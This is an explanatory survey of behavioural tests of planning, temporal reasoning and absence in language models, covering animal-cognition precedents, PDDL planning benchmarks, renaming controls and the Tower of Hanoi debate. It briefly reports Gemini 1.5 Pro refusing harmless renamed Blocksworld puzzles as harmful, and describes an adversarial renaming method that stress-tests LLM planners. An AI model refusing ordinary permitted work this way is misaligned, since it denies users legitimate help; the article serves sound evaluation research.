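# Behavioural tests of planning, temporal reasoning and representation of absent things in language models

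## What the tests are meant to detect

In a behavioural test of a language model, researchers infer an ability from what the model writes in reply to controlled inputs, without looking inside the model. Three families of these tests cover planning, reasoning about time, and the representation of absent things, which may be missing from a text, unspoken or imaginary. A typical planning item describes three blocks on a table and asks the model to list the moves that stack them in a given order. An item on time might read: "Ana moved to Lisbon after she left the bank. She left the bank after she met Tomás." The model has to put the three undated events in order. In a test of absence, the model gets a poem and a copy with one line left out, and has to say which line is missing.

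If a person got all this right, most observers would conclude that they had worked out the moves, the order of events and what was missing. A program trained on much of the public internet may reach the same answers in other ways, which is the main reason the tests are hard to interpret.

### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program that continues text. It splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the computation again. The model's weights are the numbers that govern this computation. They are set by training the model first to predict an enormous body of text, then to produce answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. The context window is the most text the model can take as input at once.

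A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it answers. Only the text carries over from one token to the next, along with stored intermediate results that the software could recompute from that text. The model therefore has no obvious place to keep an unstated number, whereas a person can think of one and keep it in mind without saying it.

A language model can write intermediate steps before its answer, called a chain of thought. Developers train reasoning models to write long ones. Later tokens can depend on these steps because the steps become part of the input. In a block-stacking problem, a reasoning model can therefore note where every block stands after each move, while a model that answers at once has to get its first move right without notes. The fact that a model writes one token at a time doesn't show whether it plans, because the computation behind a single token may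 or may not take account of words that come much later.

### Three abilities and four kinds of absence

Planning is the selection of actions by their consequences. In *Cued and Detached Representations in Animal Cognition* (1995), the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors uses a stricter criterion. An animal plans if it represents a starting situation and a goal, and can generate a representation of a partially ordered set of its own actions that leads from the situation to the goal. In a partially ordered set, some steps must precede others, while the rest can come in any order. Following a memorised recipe doesn't meet this criterion, although a recipe is a sequence of actions that reaches a goal.

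Temporal reasoning derives an order, a date or a duration from information that does not state it. Latham, Miller and Pedersen (2024), in *Mental time travel in animals*, distinguish four ways to represent when an event occurs: how long ago it was, where it falls relative to other events, where it sits on a timeline, and only that it is past or future. A creature could have one of these abilities without the others. They cite work by McCormack and Hoerl on which four-year-olds can often tell how long ago two things happened without being able to relate the two in time. The item about Ana requires only relative order, so passing it does not show that a model can derive dates or durations.

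Tasks like drawing up a timetable require both planning and temporal reasoning, but the two are easy to separate. Sorting three past events into order doesn't involve choosing an action. A plan for stacking blocks has ordered steps, but it doesn't matter whether a step takes a second or an hour.

A system represents the absent when its behaviour depends on something that is not present in the input, or not in the part of the input that the question is about. The second clause is there for cases like the poem, where the missing line stands in the original and the copy has nothing in its place. Four kinds of absence appear in the tests:

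- Something omitted from a text, such as the line of the poem.
- Something removed by an event. A story puts a coin in a box and later has someone take it out. The word "coin" is still in the text, but the right answer about the box depends on the coin's being gone.
- Something chosen but unspoken, as when a model plays a guessing game and has to stick to a secret word that appears nowhere in the conversation.
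- Something contrary to fact. If the stipulation is that water freezes at 50 degrees, the right answers follow from a world that differs from the one described in nearly all of the training text.

The coin test requires a model to keep an up-to-date record of what the text has described, while the secret-word test requires it to stay consistent about something the text never contained. Success on one kind of test is therefore weak evidence about another.

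### Why psychologists put them together

The grouping is older than language models. In 1960 the linguist Charles Hockett drew attention to displacement, language's capacity to refer to things that are not here or now. The psychologist Michael Corballis, in *Mental travels and the cognitive basis of language*, argues that displacement separates human language from animal communication and implies a capacity to recall past episodes and imagine future or fictitious ones. Psychologists call the part of this capacity that concerns time "mental time travel", a term central to a 1997 monograph by Thomas Suddendorf and Corballis. Latham and colleagues define it as the ability to re-experience or imagine events from one's own past and to envisage possible future ones, and they cite a range of studies of human cognition and the brain that found the two abilities to be closely linked.

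Gärdenfors distinguishes representations by what triggers them. A cued representation stands for something present, or at least something triggered by a recent situation. For example, a cat hears crunching in the closet and comes to believe that there is a mouse inside. A detached representation needs no such trigger. His example is a chimpanzee that walks away from a termite hill, breaks off a twig, strips its leaves, and returns to fish for termites. On his account, planning requires detached representations of both the goal and the actions, so it is a special case of dealing with absent things. In *Representation and Self-Awareness in Intentional Agents*, Brinck and Gärdenfors add conditional and counterfactual thinking to the uses of a coherent system of detached representations.

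This is a reasonable case for studying the abilities together, but it doesn't fully apply to language models. A cat sometimes has the mouse in front of it, but a text-only language model never does. Everything the model writes about mice is therefore displaced in Hockett's sense, so displacement can't be used to distinguish between such models. The definition of absence above refers to the input because inputs do vary in whether they contain the thing the right answer depends on. It is also an open question whether abilities that go together in animals with bodies and a personal past also go together in a program that learned from text.

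### Jays, ravens and a cheaper explanation

Researchers on animal behaviour have had to infer planning from behaviour alone for decades, and their disputes show how hard that is. Gärdenfors held in 1995 that only humans plan for future needs. He did not count a squirrel that stores food for the winter as a counterexample, because it goes on gathering even after someone has filled its stores. The storing looks like foresight, but the squirrel doesn't adjust it when circumstances change.

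The breakfast experiments in *Planning for the future by western scrub-jays* (Raby, Alexis, Dickinson and colleagues, 2007) seriously challenged that view. *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays’ caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) describes the design. On each of six consecutive days, each jay had access to one of two compartments. One compartment had food during the first two hours, and the other did not. On the sixth evening, the birds could store food in both compartments for the first and only time, and they stored more in the one that had offered no breakfast. In a second experiment, each compartment offered a different breakfast food, and the birds preferred to store the food that each compartment had lacked.

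Since the jays had only one chance to store food, they can't have learned from the results of earlier storing. But they might simply tend to put a food where they haven't previously found it, which would spread their supplies without any planning. In the original design, this habit and foresight lead to the same choices. Amodio and colleagues therefore rotated three compartments on a three-day cycle and the food on a two-day cycle, so that the two hypotheses predicted opposite patterns. Their Eurasian jays (nine in the first experiment, eight in the second) followed neither pattern. An even spread over the compartments described the results best, which supports neither hypothesis.

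Ravens seemed to offer clearer evidence of planning, because they succeeded at tasks unrelated to storing food. In a 2017 study by Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath, ravens learned to earn a reward by dropping a stone into an apparatus and by trading a bottle cap with a human. Later they had to choose between the useful object and three useless ones, then wait fifteen minutes, or seventeen hours in one experiment, before they could use it. They generally chose the useful object, and they passed up a small treat in favour of it. Mulcahy and Call had reported similar results for bonobos and orangutans in 2006.

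Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated both studies with a learner that cannot imagine the future at all. The learner has two memories. One, v(S→B), holds the estimated value of doing B when it perceives S. The other, w(S), holds the value that the stimulus S has acquired for its own sake. Each time the learner perceives S, does B and then perceives S′, it updates both:

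Δv(S→B) = α [u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S→B)]

Δw(S) = α [u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

Here u(S′) is the inborn value of S′, which is high for food and zero for a stone, and α is the learning rate. The learner is more likely to choose a behaviour with a higher v.

The term w(S′) passes value from later events back to earlier ones. Lind set α at 0.2 and the value of the good food at 6. If w starts at zero for the stone and the apparatus, and we ignore the small cost that Lind attached to each behaviour, then after one rewarded trial the apparatus has a value of 1.2 and the stone still has none. On the second trial the stone leads to an apparatus that now has value, so the stone's value rises to 0.24, and on the third to about 0.62. With enough repetitions it approaches the value of the food. A raven in this condition picks up the stone because the stone itself has become valuable, and need not consider what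 will happen in fifteen minutes.

The simulations reproduced the main patterns, including the rejected treats and the ravens outperforming the apes. The ravens had more training and had already learned that the useless objects led nowhere. When Lind removed w and kept only simple stimulus–response learning, the simulated animals no longer learned to choose the tool and increasingly took the small treat, so the chaining is essential. However, the simulated ravens did worse with the stone than the real ones. Lind concludes only that these studies can't rule out associative learning, which doesn't show that ravens don't plan.

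In a reply to their critics, Osvath and Kabadayi defined flexible planning as making decisions about a future that the animal can't yet perceive, in a kind of task for which it has no inborn predisposition. Lind's learner meets that definition, though it can't simulate outcomes or compare them. Anyone who thinks that planning requires comparing outcomes needs a stricter definition and a test that fits it.

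Lind's model did not cover food-storing birds. Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023), in *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, modelled them by combining hunger, a memory for stored food and learned preferences for storage sites. One rule in the model slowly raises the appeal of a site whenever the simulated bird is hungry there, which would favour the room without breakfast. The model accounted for 28 experiments about as well as a rival that replays stored events before deciding. However, Brea and colleagues tuned the models to each experiment separately, and a single setting for all 28 failed to capture the differences between experiments. The existing data do not seem to distinguish between the two processes.

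### A rule for any test

For both birds and programs, the remedy is to identify the simplest process that would pass the test and add a control that this process fails.

In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) showed each crow a baited apparatus, let it choose among five objects in another compartment five minutes later, and gave it access to the apparatus ten minutes after that. During training on this sequence, the useful tool was always a stick. In the test, the apparatus needed a stone on some trials and a hook on others, so a crow that chose the most rewarded tool would take the stick and fail. Guessing would give two correct choices in ten trials. Three of the four crows tested made nine, seven and seven, and the fourth made three.

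This rules out the simplest form of the process that Lind described, but another process could still explain the crows' choices. The crows had learned earlier which tool goes with which apparatus, so remembering an apparatus might bring its tool to mind without any thought of the future. In Gärdenfors's terms, that would be a cued representation. Boeckle and colleagues concede that they can't completely exclude associative learning, and they suggest removing or destroying the apparatus in full view of the crow as a further control. A crow that relies on the learned pairing would still take the stone, while one that anticipates what it will need would switch to the piece of apple.

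Tests on humans have the same weakness. *Measuring episodic memory and mental time travel* (Collaro, Barton and colleagues, 2024) discusses a task in which people judge whether they saw an object in the first or the second of two scenes. The task is supposed to draw on memory of a specific event. But people can do better than chance by treating a faint memory as an old one, without recalling the event.

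The issue in all these cases is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. A high score can't establish it. The evidence has to come partly from controls and partly from whether scores on tests of the same ability agree more with each other than with scores on tests of something else.

A language model can pass these tests without the ability being tested, mostly in two ways. It can rely on a surface pattern, which is a regularity of wording, format or frequency that yields the right answer. It can also benefit from contamination, which means that the test items, or close copies of them, were in its training data. Contamination is harder to control because outsiders seldom know what a commercial model's training data contained, whereas an experimenter can supervise most of what a captive crow learns about stones and boxes.

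A model could pass all three opening items without the ability they are meant to test. Three blocks can stand in only thirteen arrangements, so a model may have seen every combination of start and goal in training. Testers can use more blocks, or replace the names of blocks and moves with arbitrary words while keeping the structure of the puzzle, a technique known as obfuscation. The item about Ana mentions events in the reverse of the order they happened, so a model that assumes the two orders match would fail. But a model that always reverses the order would pass, so a fair set has to include both orders. In a rhymed poem, a missing line leaves another line without its rhyme, so a process that only tracks rhyme can find the gap. Free verse or a list of random numbers removes that clue.

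Controls can also cause failures unrelated to the ability being tested. Strange vocabulary in an obfuscated puzzle may trip up a model that could otherwise solve it. Similarly, Brea and colleagues suggest that a small sample may have hidden a real effect in a failed attempt to repeat the breakfast experiments with only six Canada jays.

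## Planning as finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal

Computer scientists wrote programs that plan long before language models existed, so planning tests come with a definition that a short program can check. Like Gärdenfors's criterion, this definition involves a starting situation, a goal and actions that lead from one to the other. But it covers only the problem and its solution, not how the solution is found, so a program can check whether a plan works but not whether the model that wrote it was planning.

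### States, actions and goals

In the simplest formalism, which researchers call STRIPS, a planning task has four parts, ⟨F, A, s₀, g⟩:

- F is a set of propositions, such as "block A is on block B". A state is the set of propositions that are true at one moment.
- A is a set of actions. Each action a has preconditions pre(a), which must be true before it can happen, a set add(a) of propositions that it makes true, and a set del(a) of propositions that it makes false.
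- s₀ is the initial state.
- g is the goal, a set of propositions that must be true at the end.

An action is possible in state s if s contains all of pre(a). It turns s into

s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

and everything it doesn't mention stays as it was. A plan is a sequence of actions in which each action is possible when its turn comes and the final state contains g. A plan is optimal if no shorter one exists.

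Blocksworld is the best-known example. It has a table, some blocks and a hand that holds one block at a time. A block is clear if nothing is on top of it and the hand isn't holding it. There are four actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X on table, X clear, hand empty | holding X | X on table, X clear, hand empty |
| Put down X | holding X | X on table, X clear, hand empty | holding X |
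| Stack X on Y | holding X, Y clear | X on Y, X clear, hand empty | holding X, Y clear |
| Unstack X from Y | X on Y, X clear, hand empty | holding X, Y clear | X on Y, X clear, hand empty |

Suppose that C is on A, B is next to them on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. A tempting plan builds the tower from the bottom up:

1. Pick up B.
2. Stack B on C.
3. Pick up A.
4. Stack A on B.

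A validator starts from the initial state and carries out the actions one by one. It can pick up B and stack it on C, which is clear. But picking up A requires A to be clear, and C is still on it. The validator rejects the plan at the third step and can report the missing precondition.

The plan works if the hand first unstacks C from A and puts it down, which brings the total to six actions. No shorter plan exists, because all three blocks have to move and each move takes two actions. The rejected plan matches the last four steps of the correct one, so a score based on similar wording would have rated it highly. A plan can also fail when every action in it is possible. If the hand clears C away and then only stacks A on B, the goal also requires B to be on C, so the validator rejects the plan.

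### PDDL and classical planners

Researchers write these tasks in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which dates from 1998. A domain file defines the kinds of facts and actions, and a task file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. In PDDL, the action of stacking one block on another looks like this:

```
(:action stack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y))
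  :effect (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (arm-empty)
               (not (holding ?x)) (not (clear ?y))))
```

Replacing every name with an arbitrary string gives the same action:

```
(:action q7f
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (zk2 ?x) (v9t ?y))
  :effect (and (m4d ?x ?y) (v9t ?x) (b8w)
               (not (zk2 ?x)) (not (v9t ?y))))
```

A classical planner, a program that searches for plans in tasks like these, does equally well with either version. It explores the states reachable from the initial one, using a rough estimate of the remaining distance to decide where to look next. One such estimate ignores del(a), as if nothing ever stopped being true, which makes the remaining problem far easier. The calculation doesn't use the names of the actions and facts. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) compared an estimate of this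 kind with the true length of the shortest plan in three sets of small problems, and found an average rank correlation of 0.93.

### PlanBench and the renamed blocks

Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues (2023) objected in *PlanBench* that most claims about planning in language models rested on everyday tasks, where a model may just retrieve what it knows about the world. Their benchmark, first released in 2022, uses formal domains instead. In the main test, the model receives the rules of Blocksworld in English and one solved problem, and has to write a plan for a new problem. Software translates the plan into PDDL and checks whether it is valid. GPT-4 solved 206 of 600 problems (34.3%), and an earlier model, InstructGPT-3, solved 41.

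PlanBench also includes tasks that involve reasoning about plans. One is meant to test whether a model recognises a goal in a new form. The prompt gives a problem with its solution, then the same problem with the goal conditions in a different order. InstructGPT-3 passed 77.8% of these items, but a model can pass by copying the plan from the prompt. InstructGPT-3 solved 6.8% of new problems, which suggests that copying explains much of its score on the reordered ones.

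The Blocksworld problems are small, with at most five blocks and shortest plans of at most 16 steps. Five blocks can be arranged in 501 ways, and ten in almost 59 million. Models may also have learned about stacking blocks from ordinary text, so Valmeekam and colleagues added versions that replace the original names with misleading words (Mystery Blocksworld) or random strings.

Early models almost completely failed the renamed problems. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024), no conventional language model reached 5% on them. Llama 3.1 405B solved 376 of the 600 ordinary problems without a worked example, but only five of the renamed ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer the renamed problems because it classed them as harmful, so its failure isn't evidence about its planning ability. GPT-4 still solved only 10% when the prompt included a key that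 translated the strange names back into the ordinary ones, so difficulty in guessing what the words stood for can't fully explain its failure.

OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did far better, solving 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the renamed ones. To check whether the published set of misleading names had leaked into its training data, Valmeekam and colleagues made a new version with random strings as names, and the score fell to 37.3%. However, they also switched from English descriptions to PDDL, so the change of format may have contributed to the further drop.

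o1-preview solved 23.6% of 110 larger problems that used ordinary names and needed at least 20 steps. It seemed to have a limit on how much reasoning it could write, which may have lowered this score. The classical planner Fast Downward solved all the problems in the main set, taking about a quarter of a second on each.

### New problems from a planning competition

Many planning problems have been public for decades, so they are likely to be in models' training data. In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, Goebel and Zips (2025) gave nine models 93 problems from competitions held between 2000 and 2014. The best two, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode, solved 63.4%. Models without long reasoning did unusually well at planning elevator trips, and Goebel and Zips suspect those problems were in the training data.

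In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, 360 in total. The tasks are much bigger than PlanBench's. The largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks, and some plans have more than a thousand steps.

Each prompt contained the domain and task files in PDDL, solved examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. The models had one attempt per task and no tools, and VAL, a standard validator, checked their plans. Any valid plan counted, however long. For comparison, three classical planners had thirty minutes and eight gibibytes of memory per task. LAMA, a common baseline, solved 204 tasks. DecStar solved 227 and Scorpion Maidu solved 234. Both had won a track of the 2023 competition.

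In the version of May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, more than any of the planners. When random strings replaced all the names, it solved 231. GPT-5 fell from 205 to 152 and DeepSeek-R1 from 157 to 93. GPT-4.1 solved 20 tasks with ordinary names and none with random strings, while GPT-3.5 solved none in either version. The results by domain, out of 45 tasks each, are as follows:

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordinary names | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random strings | GPT-5, ordinary names | GPT-5, random strings |
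|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Floortile (robots paint a floor) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Transport (deliveries) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| Childsnack (sandwiches and allergies) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Miconic (an elevator) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
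| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |

Gemini's overall lead comes from Childsnack and Spanner, where the same pattern of actions recurs many times. On the other six domains together, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 tasks and Gemini 156. A different selection of domains could easily have reversed the ranking, so the overall difference of 245 tasks to 234 deserves little weight. It is more important that a general-purpose language model now performs in the same range as specialised planners on previously unpublished problems. However, it uses far more computation than the planners, which typically need seconds on a single processor core.

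### What renaming can and can't prove

A drop in the score after renaming shows that the model was using the meaning of the names, but it doesn't show that the model can't plan. In ordinary text, people who pick something up are then holding it, so the words alone suggest what an action does. A model may have passed the original test by using such associations to choose each step, without searching for a plan. But a model that does search for a plan may also use them to keep track of the rules, and would then make more mistakes when it has to remember that "q7f" requires "zk2".

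In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) trained a small language model to invent new names for the terms in planning problems, rewarding it whenever a target model's plan didn't work. A symbolic solver confirmed that every renamed problem was still solvable. In a simple task where an agent has to reach an object on a grid, the renaming reduced DeepSeek-R1's success rate from 97% to 29%.

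In a follow-up test, DeepSeek-R1 had to work out what the strange names meant before it planned anything. It recovered most of the meanings and solved most of the tasks when given them in its own translation, even for the sets of names on which it had failed most often. The results for Blocksworld were similar, although the model recovered somewhat fewer of the names. The failures in the original test therefore seem to come from having to interpret and plan at the same time. GPT-4 had failed in 2024 even with a translation key, so the same kind of drop in performance can have different causes in different models.

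The size of the drop also depends on what the new names are. On Blocksworld, DeepSeek-R1 solved 89% of problems with ordinary names, 56% with random English words and 33% with the names designed to mislead it. In a task about fetching a key and unlocking a door, random words lowered its score by only ten percentage points, while the misleading names lowered it from 83% to 14%. A result from one naming scheme is therefore not a general measure of how much a model depends on words.

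Debnath and colleagues replaced the names in 40 Blocksworld problems with meaningless ones in stages. Qwen 2.5-72B, a model without long reasoning, solved 67.5% of the problems with the original names, 47.5% with half the names replaced, and 40.0% with all of them replaced. The problems were otherwise identical, so a change in difficulty can't explain the decline. However, the sample is small, and the 95% confidence intervals for the first and last scores overlap slightly. The problems were also easy enough that a simple exhaustive search could solve them in at most 12 steps. Neither this study nor Obadinma and Zhu's used a model as recent as Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they don't show whether its small drop is typical of newer models.

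That small drop is also hard to interpret. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote considerably more reasoning when the names were random and sometimes hit the limit of 65,536 tokens, so it may have lost some of the 14 tasks because it ran out of tokens. But its score may also have held up partly because it recognised the puzzles. Google lets users read the model's reasoning, and Corrêa and colleagues found that it consistently identified four domains from their structure alone: Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport. It never identified the other four. When the rules describe pushing things around a grid, for example, the model might infer that the puzzle is Sokoban and use what it had learned about Sokoban, despite the renaming.

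If recognition were propping up the score, Gemini should have lost few tasks in the domains it recognised and many in the others. Adding up the table gives a different picture:

| | Ordinary names | Random strings | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, four recognised domains | 104 | 97 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, four unrecognised domains | 141 | 134 | 7 |
| GPT-5, the same first four | 73 | 43 | 30 |
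| GPT-5, the same last four | 132 | 109 | 23 |

Gemini lost seven tasks in each group, so recognition can't account for most of its success with random strings. This is decent evidence, but the scores are noisy. With random strings instead of ordinary names, Gemini solved four more Transport tasks, and an earlier version, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved ten more Spanner tasks. The meaningless names are unlikely to have helped, so scores from single attempts must vary by several tasks by chance. A model can also draw on a familiar type of puzzle without naming it in its reasoning.

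The difference is clearer for GPT-5, which lost 41% of its solved tasks in the first four domains and 17% in the last four. DeepSeek-R1 lost 76% and 24%. Perhaps these models learned the first four puzzles well under their usual names and fail to match the disguised versions to them. The first four may also be harder to follow without meaningful words, and the available data don't distinguish between these explanations.

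Recognition matters because some domains can be solved with a fixed procedure. In Blocksworld, one can put every block on the table and then build the required towers from the bottom up, as Gemini often did. This works for any number of blocks and never requires choosing between alternatives, although the plans can be longer than necessary. A model using this procedure still has to apply it to hundreds of blocks without a mistake, but it doesn't have to work out how to reach the goal.

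Renaming can't remove this possibility, because the structure of the puzzle stays the same, but new rules can. *Reasoning Core* (2025) generates planning domains at random, so the model has no familiar puzzle to recognise. However, randomly generated problems can be easy. One sample task has a single action with no preconditions, and the model only has to apply it to two objects. A good test would need new domains and a check that solving them takes some search.

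### Why models can solve tasks and fail questions about them

*ACPBench Hard* seems to contradict the competition results. In it, Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *ACPBench Hard*, break planning down into eight questions that classical planners have to answer while they search. They wrote ten questions of each type for each of 13 domains, 1,040 in total, and tested 15 models. Most scores were below 65%:

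| Task | What the model has to give | GPT-4o | o1-preview | Best of the 15 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability | every action possible now | 25% | 44% | 44% |
| Progression | everything one action makes true or false | 78% | 89% | 89% |
| Reachability | a fact that can never become true | 32% | 66% | 68% |
| Action reachability | an action that can never become possible | 1% | 12% | 13% |
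| Validation | the position of the first impossible action in a sequence | 62% | 26% | 78% |
| Justification | a shorter plan, after removing one or two unnecessary actions | 54% | 46% | 65% |
| Landmarks | a fact that must become true at some point in every plan | 29% | 56% | 56% |
| Next action | an action that begins a shortest plan | 55% | 80% | 80% |

It seems odd that a model could write valid plans of several hundred steps without being able to list the actions currently possible. Part of the explanation is that the studies tested different models, since Kokel and colleagues did not test GPT-5 or any Gemini model. But the choice of models can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-R1 appears in both studies, perhaps in different versions. It solved 157 of the 360 competition tasks but answered only 5% of the applicability questions correctly.

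Kokel and colleagues also limited answers to 1,000 tokens, or 4,000 for two open models from OpenAI. DeepSeek-R1 normally writes a long chain of thought before answering, so it may often have reached the limit first. It scored lower than DeepSeek V3, which doesn't reason at length, on six of the eight tasks. The two OpenAI models did not do well even with the higher limit, but 4,000 tokens is far fewer than the tens of thousands that Gemini sometimes used on a competition task.

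An applicability question also requires a complete list of the possible actions, with no credit for a partial answer, whereas a planner needs only one possible and useful action at each step. If a state allows eight actions and a model has a 90% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, it will give a perfect list only 43% of the time. When Kokel and colleagues gave partial credit, scores rose from 44% to 57% for o1-preview and from 10% to 38% for Mixtral 8x22B, an open model.

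Reachability and landmarks are harder still, since they are claims about all possible sequences of actions. Finding one sequence that leads to a fact is enough to show that it can become true, but showing that it never can requires ruling out every sequence. A model may be good at the first task and bad at the second. The PlanBench results for o1-preview fit this distinction. When Valmeekam and colleagues added a condition that made the goal impossible, the model identified only 27% of the problems as unsolvable, and in 54% of cases it wrote a full plan that couldn't work.

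The next-action question is also stricter than the competition tasks, because its answer has to lie on a shortest plan, while those tasks allowed detours. A model that picks such an action 80% of the time would almost never complete a 20-step plan without a detour, but it could still reach the goal by a longer route.

Some wrong answers have little to do with planning. When o1-preview gave the wrong position for the first impossible action, it was off by one in 86% of cases, which looks more like a counting error than a misunderstanding of the plan. In the justification task, Llama 3.1 405B sometimes produced a valid plan that was shorter than the original but didn't consist of the original's steps. This counted as a mistake because the task was to find unnecessary steps.

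Finally, the questions describe each domain in everyday English, so the reader may have to infer some of the rules. One description includes the rules that trucks drive within a city and airplanes fly between airports, but omits the rule that a truck must be at the same place as a package to load it. In the competition tasks, the models received the exact rules in PDDL. When Kokel and colleagues added the PDDL files to the English text, DeepSeek V3's average score rose from 39% to 47%, but most of the gap remained.

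A model may therefore be able to find plans despite scoring low on *ACPBench Hard*, and may do well on the competition tasks without understanding everything its plans depend on. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports low scores on the same questions for newer open models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Written reasoning helped these models much more with single steps than with reachability and landmarks. The competition tasks only require a plan, so they can't show whether the best commercial models have the same weakness.

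## Planning told apart from execution and from stored routes

A validator checks only the plan a model writes, so its result can mislead in two ways. A model may have a correct method for solving a puzzle but get one move wrong out of two hundred, and the validator then rejects the whole plan. The validator will also accept a correct route that the model reproduced from its training data or prompt without planning.

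### How small errors add up

Execution means carrying out the steps of a plan, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, define it. Suppose that a model has the right plan and gets each step right with probability p. If errors are independent and the model never corrects one, it completes t steps with probability pᵗ. At 99% accuracy per step, a 100-step plan succeeds 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time. Small differences in p matter a great deal for longer plans:

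| Accuracy per step | 100 steps | 255 steps | 1,023 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 8% | 0.003% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 77% | 36% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, it succeeds half the time on problems of length ln 0.5 / ln p. That length is about 69 steps when p is 99% and 693 when p is 99.9%. A test with short problems would hardly distinguish these two models.

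To measure execution alone, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list that pairs common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The words supply the plan, so the model doesn't have to decide what to do. Almost all the models got the first turn right nearly every time. But when they had to answer without intermediate steps, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

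The accuracy of single turns also fell as the task went on, so p isn't constant. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals was wrong. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, whether or not that total was right. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the models made. Larger models handled long records better, but not records full of errors. Qwen3 models in reasoning mode did not make more errors after earlier ones, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

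Reasoning also made much longer tasks possible. When Sinha and colleagues supplied all the words at once, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula above, that is about 99.99% accuracy per step for GPT-5 and 99.8% for Gemini. However, numbers can be added in any order, which makes this task easier than a puzzle where each move depends on the one before.

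### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, a paper from Apple started a public argument about whether reasoning models can reason. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested them on four puzzles that can be made harder by adding pieces. The Tower of Hanoi attracted the most attention. It has three pegs and n disks of different sizes, which start on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

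Before the largest disk can move, the other n − 1 must move to the middle peg, and afterwards they must move again, onto the largest disk. The minimum number of moves is therefore T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1, which equals 2ⁿ − 1. Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

Shojaee and colleagues gave models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 25 attempts at each puzzle size and up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator checked every move, and any valid solution counted. In all four puzzles, accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near the point of collapse, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. When the prompt included an algorithm for solving the puzzle, the models still failed at about the same size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning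 models don't develop problem-solving skills that generalise.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) raised two main objections. The first was that the models had too little room to write out long solutions, or stopped early because they judged the list of moves too long. The second was that some versions of the river-crossing puzzle had no solution, yet Shojaee and colleagues had counted the models' failures to solve them. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents share a boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present. It cannot be solved with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Lawsen credited Claude Opus with most of the writing and, according to The Decoder, later called the comment a joke filled with errors, but the objection about the river-crossing puzzle was correct.

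In a later version of their study, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the crossings with six or more pairs and the towers with more than 12 disks. They pointed out that models had already failed the three-pair crossing, which takes 11 moves.

Output limits can't explain the collapse at eight disks. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, the solution takes about 2,550 tokens, and he acknowledged that most models failed well before they reached their output limits. Stopping early can't explain it either, because the models made illegal or wrong moves, typically around move 40 of 255. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still began to fail around eight disks. But this method removes only the output limit. The model still has to get all 255 moves right, and with 99% accuracy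 per move it would do so 8% of the time.

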